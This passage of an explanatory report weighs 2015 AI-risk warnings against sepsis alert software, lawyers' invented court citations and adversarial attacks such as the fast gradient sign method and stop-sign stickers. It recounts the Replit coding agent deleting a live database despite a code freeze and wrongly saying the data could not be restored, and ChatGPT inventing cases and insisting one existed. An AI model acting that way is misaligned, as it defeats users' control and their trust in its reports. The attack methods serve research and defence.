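Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each trained to correct the remaining errors of those before it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also changed the training target to Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own past patients.

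Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had started to act. This largely answers the criticism that the score merely reflects what doctors have already done.

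The model still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so the same score meant different things at different hospitals. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases.

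A model that correctly predicts the new target, the onset of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, can still warn doctors later than they would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patients met that definition.

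According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. No one has yet shown whether the new version reduces deaths.

### TREWS and the evidence that alerts save lives

The most prominent success is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals and accounted for chronic conditions that can look like sepsis. After feedback from staff, they made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. Staff then evaluate the alert in the patient's record and say whether they agree.

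*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports results from 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and staff evaluated 89 percent of them. TREWS identified 82 percent of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Both rates are much better than those of the first version of Epic's model in Michigan, though the studies defined and counted cases differently.

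In *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of almost 19 percent. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random. Clinicians may respond fastest to patients with obvious symptoms, or on well-staffed wards where care is better anyway. Prompt responses were therefore associated with better survival but may not have caused it. A trial in which only some wards received the alerts would provide stronger evidence.

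Such trials are uncommon. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a review of 36 studies of sepsis alerts, included only six randomized trials and only four studies of machine learning. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. Before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate this benefit, because a new alert may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more patients survive.

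*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to usual care or a machine-learning alert. About 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent in the other group. In a larger randomized trial in Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues (2025) found that a simple electronic alert without machine learning, based on blood pressure, breathing rate and mental state, reduced deaths in hospital. These trials suggest that alerts can help, but a fair test of AI would compare it with a simple rule as well as with no alert.

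### When doctors and software work together

All these systems leave the decision to a clinician, on the assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* by combining the results of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

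When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrules it in 12, correcting four errors but replacing eight right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right in only 86 cases. To improve on the software, the doctor must recognize when it is wrong, as must a driver supervising an automated car. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as a diagnosis, while combinations tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

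Working with AI may also weaken doctors' ability to work without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterward.

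This fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade with disuse, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose them. The study was not randomized, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of examinations in that period, a lower rate than they had earlier without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

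The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard or to a system in which AI first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and without a significant increase in false alarms.

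Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, since these cancers include those that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that reducing the workload did not clearly increase the number of missed cancers. MASAI used the software mainly to decide how much human attention each image needed. A radiologist still examined every image, so the radiologists were doing the task themselves, unlike a driver supervising an automated car.

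### Errors that no code inspection would find

Epic's first model ran as coded. An inspector could have seen that its designers had chosen to use antibiotics as an input and billing codes to define the target. But reading the code would not have shown how much the model's accuracy depended on doctors having already acted. This was a learned error that only tests on patient records revealed. Variation between hospitals also appears only when someone tests the model on local patients.

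The surge in alerts during the pandemic arose when the patients and their illnesses changed while the software stayed the same, so it was not a programming error either. Whether it counts as a learned error is uncertain, because nobody showed that the additional alerts were less accurate.

### Verdict on hospital software

Hospital software made serious errors, but the studies do not show how many patients those errors harmed. The Michigan researchers documented missed cases and wasted attention, but not deaths caused by the model. The errors closely match the 2015 concern about systems built with machine learning, though the heading "programming errors" describes them poorly. Dietterich was right that a new disease would test such software, although the evidence that COVID-19 disrupted the hospitals' use of the alerts is clearer than the evidence that it made the model less accurate.

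In Michigan, Epic's first model added little to what doctors did without it. TREWS and the Swedish screening system appear to have done better, though the evidence is much stronger for the Swedish one. Dietterich and Horvitz's praise of hospital AI was therefore justified for some systems but not for one of the most widely used.

Thorough testing worked as a remedy when people did it. Independent tests exposed the faults of Epic's first model, and the second version performed better on the same patients. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before those tests appeared, and many kept it after the second was available.

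## Invented court citations and deleted databases: errors of language models

Dietterich and Horvitz published their warning about software errors seven years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Chatbots run on language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing with likely words. Epic's sepsis model could only produce a score from 0 to 100, but a language model can draft a legal brief or, if connected to other software, run commands on a computer. The 2015 texts did not foresee such systems, so language models' errors show how well the warning applies to machines it was not written about.

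### Why a fluent answer can be false

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

In the first stage of training, a model learns which texts are probable. Spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of examples, but birthdays don't. If someone's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for preferring it to the other 364 dates, which look just as plausible in a sentence. Kalai and colleagues link this to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and false ones when half are valid:

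rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of sorting errors

A model that would sort 10 percent of the statements wrongly should therefore produce false ones at least about 20 percent of the time. The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities match its training text. Similarly, if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Both results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

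Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such mistakes, but common tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so "I don't know" would score higher.

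Another cause, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer answers that agree with them. The paper cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, but also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Developers may therefore be able to make false statements much rarer, but not eliminate them.

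In each of these explanations, the false statement is an error the model learned in training, not the result of a faulty line of code. The training software does what its engineers intended.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed a two-year deadline under an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a powerful search engine.

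Judge P. Kevin Castel reproduced several of the prompts in *Mata v. Avianca*, his June 2023 ruling on the lawyers' conduct. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, included judges' names and a docket number. The decision changed from a claim over one man's death to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

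Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz could not find *Varghese* either. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases.

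Asking the same chatbot was not an independent check. In 2026, a Louisiana lawyer similarly asked the chatbot Claude to correct invented quotations that a clerk had found in his draft, then filed the result without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

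Castel found that Schwartz and LoDuca had acted in bad faith. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm.

He attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling as an appendix. Westlaw and Lexis then both imported its text and added links to the cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days. Only one other court has since cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

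### Are invented citations becoming more common?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. He had collected 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged, so its total is not a count of punishments. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the entries in October 2026 and found that 116 of the 587 American ones involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. When courts ordered lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000.

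The trend looks different depending on the count. Langham (2026) broke down the American entries by year, and Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reported a separate Canadian count.

| Cases counted | Figures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database, worldwide, by quarter of 2026 | 462, 435, 376 | Falling |
| Charlotin's database, United States, by year | 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, 668 in 2026 to late July | Rising |
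| Canadian database, by year | 8 in 2024, 104 in 2025, 146 in 2026 to late September | Rising |

The first two rows are compatible. If the problem grew quickly during 2025 and peaked in early 2026, the annual total would be higher in 2026 even as quarterly figures fell. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) described the problem as accelerating because it compared the first half of 2026 with all of 2025.

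Some of the quarterly decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so roughly 30 or more of the new entries must have been decided in earlier quarters. Courts also rule weeks or months after a brief is filed, which delays any sign of improvement.

Publicity can inflate the trend, since judges and opposing lawyers now look for fake citations and people send Charlotin cases they find. But his database misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that a court dealt with without a written decision. Lexis and Westlaw also flag suspected fake citations, so the American total does not depend on his judgment alone. UNC Law Library found that in June 2026 he had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached such warnings to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797.

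Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and he attributes the recent decline largely to better AI models and tools. Courts handle millions of cases a year, so he is probably right that detected fakes are rare. But nobody knows how many briefs people write with AI, so an error rate can't be calculated from his data.

### What tests of newer models show

Direct tests only partly support Charlotin's explanation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early comparison in which 55 percent of the academic references generated by GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18 percent for its successor, GPT-4. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from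 mid-2024. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the test does not show how often the models on sale in late 2026 invent citations.

Better tools could also reduce fake citations in court, even without better models. A chatbot that searches a legal database before answering can find real cases that its underlying model would not recall. But searching does not remove the risk. In a case decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool sold by Westlaw, and the court warned that errors remain possible even with products from trusted legal publishers, according to Vaquill.

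False statements are hardest to measure on obscure subjects, where testers may not know the right answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models about things that do not exist, so any description must be invented. Models behaved similarly when asked about real but rare concepts, which suggests that specialized questions in law and medicine carry more risk than an average error rate would indicate.

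Software can also look for the errors afterward. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, working in several steps with access to outside information, caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0 percent. This implies that about 41 percent of its warnings were correct, or roughly three false alarms for every two errors caught. Lawyers could start ignoring such a checker, like nurses who receive too many sepsis alerts.

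### The deleted Replit database

A language model that can run commands may cause harm before anyone reads or relies on its output. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

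Lemkin posted the exchange on the social network X. The agent had told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling back the database. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is not evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated that explanation in the same way as its other text.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode for planning work without changing code.

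The model made a learned error by producing a destructive command despite the instruction, and an ordinary design fault in Replit's software let the command reach live data. Separate databases protect the data even when a model ignores a plain-English request such as Lemkin's freeze. Human engineers also delete live databases, as one at the software company GitLab did in 2017, so a single incident does not show that agents are worse.

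### Are the users at fault?

Judges generally blame the person who files an invented citation. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that lawyers must make sure that what they submit is accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit announced in 2024 that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct, according to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026). The notice itself cited the wrong rule, apparently because of a missing digit, though there is no evidence that AI was involved.

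The argument is strong for lawyers, who usually have days to look up a case and are paid to do so, while a Tesla driver may have two seconds to correct the car. Schwartz also had a clear warning when he could not find *Varghese*.

It is weaker for people without lawyers, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's analysis. Many can't afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by cheap AI tools. These users are still responsible for what they file, but the companies that offer the chatbots know far more about the risk.

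Even people whose job is to check sources miss invented ones. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations that got past expert reviewers in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case over an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used AI to draft the order.

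Deciding that users should pay does not settle whether the software made an error. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin says the trouble arises because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". This is another case of automation complacency, which developers can expect in some users.

### Testing without a specification

Dietterich and Horvitz took the testing of autopilots and spacecraft as their model. The makers of these systems work from a specification, a written statement of what the software must do under given conditions. For example, a specification might require an autopilot to stay within 100 feet of its assigned altitude in winds up to a certain speed. Testers can then simulate thousands of flights and mark each one as a pass or a failure.

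Nobody can write such a statement for everything a chatbot might be asked. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. More importantly, testers often have no rule for judging the output. A request for a persuasive legal argument has many good answers, and experts may disagree about which ones are sound. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that every text is either valid or an error, but a tester would still need a way to tell which. Mathematical guarantees for trained networks also cover only properties that someone can state exactly.

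The second process that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed, which would compare a system's actions with its designer's intentions, also needs those intentions in a usable form. For some parts of a task, people can supply them. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American court cases by the company LawDistrict:

| Error | Share | What a checker must establish |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% | Whether the case is in a complete database |
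| The quotation is false | 20% | Whether the words appear in the decision |
| The brief misrepresents a real case | 26% | What the decision means and whether it supports the argument |

Conventional software could in principle catch the first two kinds, almost three-quarters of the total, if it had access to every court decision. Catching the third kind requires legal judgment, and Liu and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled with subtle errors. As fake cases become easier to detect, misreadings of real cases may make up a growing share of the errors. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported a similar warning from a legal scholar in October.

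Replit's remedy worked on the same principle. "Never change the live database" is a testable specification, unlike "write good code," and engineers can enforce it with access controls outside the model.

### Verdict on language models

Language models have caused the kind of harm the warning about software errors describes, though here it was mostly wasted time and money and lost credibility. As with the hospital software, the errors were mainly learned, although Replit's lack of a barrier around live data fits the 2015 heading of "programming errors".

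We don't know how the harm from language models' errors compares with the harm that would have occurred without them. Lawyers misquoted cases before ChatGPT existed, and nobody has compared the error rates of briefs written with and without AI.

The testing that Dietterich and Horvitz recommended can't be fully transferred from autopilots to free-form language. Looking up every citation catches invented ones when people do it, and access controls can keep an agent away from live data, but neither can establish that a model's legal reasoning or code is correct.

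## Altered stop signs: the attacks that researchers expected

The second 2015 warning was about people who make AI systems fail on purpose. Researchers had published one way to do this two years earlier, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone alters slightly so that a trained model misreads it. The best-known example is a stop sign with a few stickers, which a self-driving car might take for a speed limit sign.

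### How a tiny change adds up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet had labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a label of their choice. People could barely see the changes, but AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in the paper's illustration as an ostrich.

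Random noise does much less damage than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51 percent correctly classified, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none. Some altered digits also fooled models other than the one they were made for, including models trained on different examples. The share that did so ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair of models. An attacker might therefore be able to develop an attack using their own model, without seeing the real system.

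Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum, where thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large change in the total. Some researchers had at first suspected the opposite, that the networks were too irregular.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, and a linear model multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, which the eye cannot see. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by one step and lowers every value that has a negative weight by one step. The score then rises by

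150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts its score into a probability with the same formula as Epic's first sepsis model, a score of −2 means a probability of 12 percent, and the new score of 3.9 means 98 percent. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each step at random, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the score would typically have shifted by only about 0.015.

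A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but calculus supplies a substitute. The gradient of the network's error shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would make the error larger or smaller. Goodfellow and his co-authors used this in the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *J* the error that training is meant to reduce. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, and ε sets how far every value moves. With ε at 0.25, people can see the change but can still read the handwritten digits. One network misread 89.4 percent of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

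### Stickers on a real sign

Changing a stop sign is a more worrying attack than editing the image inside a car's computer, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the car. But the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of a stop sign taken under different conditions. They confined the pattern to the surface of the sign, used colors a printer could reproduce, and shaped some versions to look like graffiti.

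The team built two sign classifiers, one trained on 17 common American signs and the other mostly on German ones. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier reported the wrong sign that the researchers had chosen, a speed limit sign. They photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video.

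| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American signs | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates come from conditions that favored the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues knew every detail of the classifiers and cropped each image by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the pattern. With semi-random cropping, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in only 70 percent of images for the first classifier and 60 percent for the second. The classifiers still mislabeled 90 and 100 percent of the images, respectively, which could also be dangerous. The car in the experiment only carried a phone, so the tests could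 not show how a self-driving car would behave.

### Does the attack work on a moving car?

A classifier labels an image that already shows one sign, but a car first needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection after Eykholt's group shared its data. Eykholt's group replied that an improved version of its attack could fool a detector too.

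Researchers then tested attacks on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign-recognition system on the road, even though the researchers had no access to its inner workings. The same year, the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese company Tencent showed that a few small stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot steer toward the oncoming lane. This is closer to a dangerous outcome than a misread sign, because the car acted on the false lane marking. But the test was staged, and a driver watching the road could have steered back.

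*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but most did not work against others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

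A rough calculation shows that a car is harder to fool if it remembers the stop signs it recognizes. Suppose stickers fool a classifier in 84.8 percent of frames, the car checks ten frames, and errors in different frames are independent. If the car goes by the majority, the attack succeeds about 99 percent of the time. If the car remembers a stop sign after recognizing it in any one frame, the attack must fool all ten, and the probability of that is 0.848¹⁰, or about 19 percent. The true difference would be smaller because errors in neighboring frames tend to occur together. The same memory could also help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one misread frame might be enough.

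Extra sensors help less with signs than with obstacles. Radar and lidar can detect a truck that a camera misses, but reading a printed speed limit depends mainly on the camera. A detailed map is a better safeguard, because a car that has stored a stop sign's location does not rely entirely on reading the sign.

### Training against the worst case

The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images as an attacker would and teach the network the correct labels anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent in this way. Later researchers described the procedure as a minimum over a maximum:

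min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The term inside the brackets represents an attacker choosing the change δ, no bigger than ε in any pixel value, that raises the error most. Outside the brackets, training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of that worst error. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it by taking several small gradient steps for every image in every round of training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that this can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

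Many inventors of other defenses thought theirs needed less computation or worked better, and most were wrong. A common mistake was to make the gradient useless to attackers without removing the weakness. Standard attacks, which follow the gradient, then failed, and the network looked safe until someone estimated the gradient another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of the nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers later broke many newer defenses whose inventors had tried to account for attacks tailored to them.

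These failures led to shared tests. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defenses by their accuracy under a fixed set of strong attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a better attack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. The table shows selected entries from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

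| Year of publication | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 entry was still in first place almost two years later. It had used 300 million additional synthetic images for a task with only ten possible answers. With 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench was 42.66 percent. Four published defenses near the bottom of the ten-class ranking scored below 2 percent, hardly better than no defense at all.

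Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The difference looks small in the table because the undefended network there is an older design. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that the robust ones are substantially less accurate on normal images. Its reference model, which has no defense, correctly labels 99.44 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images.

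### What a proof can guarantee

Researchers use certification to try to prove that no attack within stated limits can succeed, whereas good results on a leaderboard show only that known attacks failed. Suppose a model takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b*, and answers "stop sign" whenever the score is positive. Both inputs are 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

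Verification software passes such ranges through a network layer by layer. The simplest methods allow for every input taking its worst value at once, even when that combination cannot occur, so the ranges tend to widen at each layer. After many layers, the range may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network is safe. Newer software handles networks with millions of weights, but mainly when the permitted change is very small or developers have trained the network to be easy to verify.

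Certification can come with low accuracy on normal images. One certified network on RobustBench, which has only five layers, correctly labeled just 44.73 percent of them, too few for any practical use. Its developers proved that 32.24 percent of the test images keep their correct label under any permitted change. Under actual attacks, the network still labeled 32.64 percent correctly, so the proof covered almost every image that withstood them.

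A statistical method called randomized smoothing works on networks of any size. The system adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of an image and chooses the label that most copies receive. If a share *p* of all noisy copies get that label, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 84 percent, the guarantee covers changes up to about 0.5 in length. The invisible change in the worked example above has a length of √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is too long for this guarantee. The system also has to estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

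A proof covers only the kind of change it specifies. A sticker changes a small part of the image a lot, so a proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value does not cover it. Neither kind of proof can show that the network will read a new sign correctly before anyone alters it.

### The search for real victims

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies argued that attackers mostly use simple tactics against AI systems. In a talk the following February, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm and near-harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

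They also obtained data from a security company that uses AI to detect phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to review. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that evaded the detector.

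This sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. A successful adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow's digits did, so the detector would have passed such a page as harmless and the experts would never have seen it. The data therefore show that crude tricks work, but they cannot rule out more sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this limit, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

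Crude tricks are still attacks on AI. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, reports that both academic studies and analyses of real phishing pages show people evading phishing detectors. Criminals have a motive to evade them because every page that gets through can earn money. But they had the same motive when filters ran on hand-written rules, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from the AI component.

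The evidence is similar for malware and network intrusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests gradient-based attacks but notes that a real adversary might make random changes and keep the ones that work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Outsiders usually cannot see such a system's model weights or submit test inputs to it, and simple changes that require neither are easier to make.

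*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) has a section on "notable attack incidents", but its examples involving credit card fraud, spam filters and self-driving cars are all demonstrations by researchers. According to the survey, such attacks had not yet caused widespread financial loss.

The ATLAS collection, kept by the American non-profit MITRE, also mixes researchers' exercises with real crimes, so the number of entries is not a count of victims. In one real case, two people in China defeated the facial recognition of a local tax system and, by ATLAS's account, fraudulently collected $77 million. They fed the system manipulated video made from photographs of other people's faces. This attack on image recognition did serious harm, but it worked by impersonation, since the video showed the face the system was checking for. It did not use an adversarial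 example, which a person sees as one thing and a model classifies as another.

None of these sources documents anyone being injured or losing money because someone computed an adversarial example. The search of the incident database is more than three years old, and nobody has published an equally direct one since. Some attacks could also have gone unnoticed, especially those on malware detectors, which raise no alert when an attack succeeds. Stickers on a road sign are harder to miss because they would still be there when investigators arrived.

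### Why attackers and companies lost interest

Someone who wants to cause a crash at an intersection can steal the stop sign with a wrench. This requires no research team and endangers every driver, not only those whose cars use a particular network. Altering the sign is better only for someone who wants to fool machines without people noticing, and nobody has found an obvious way to profit from that.

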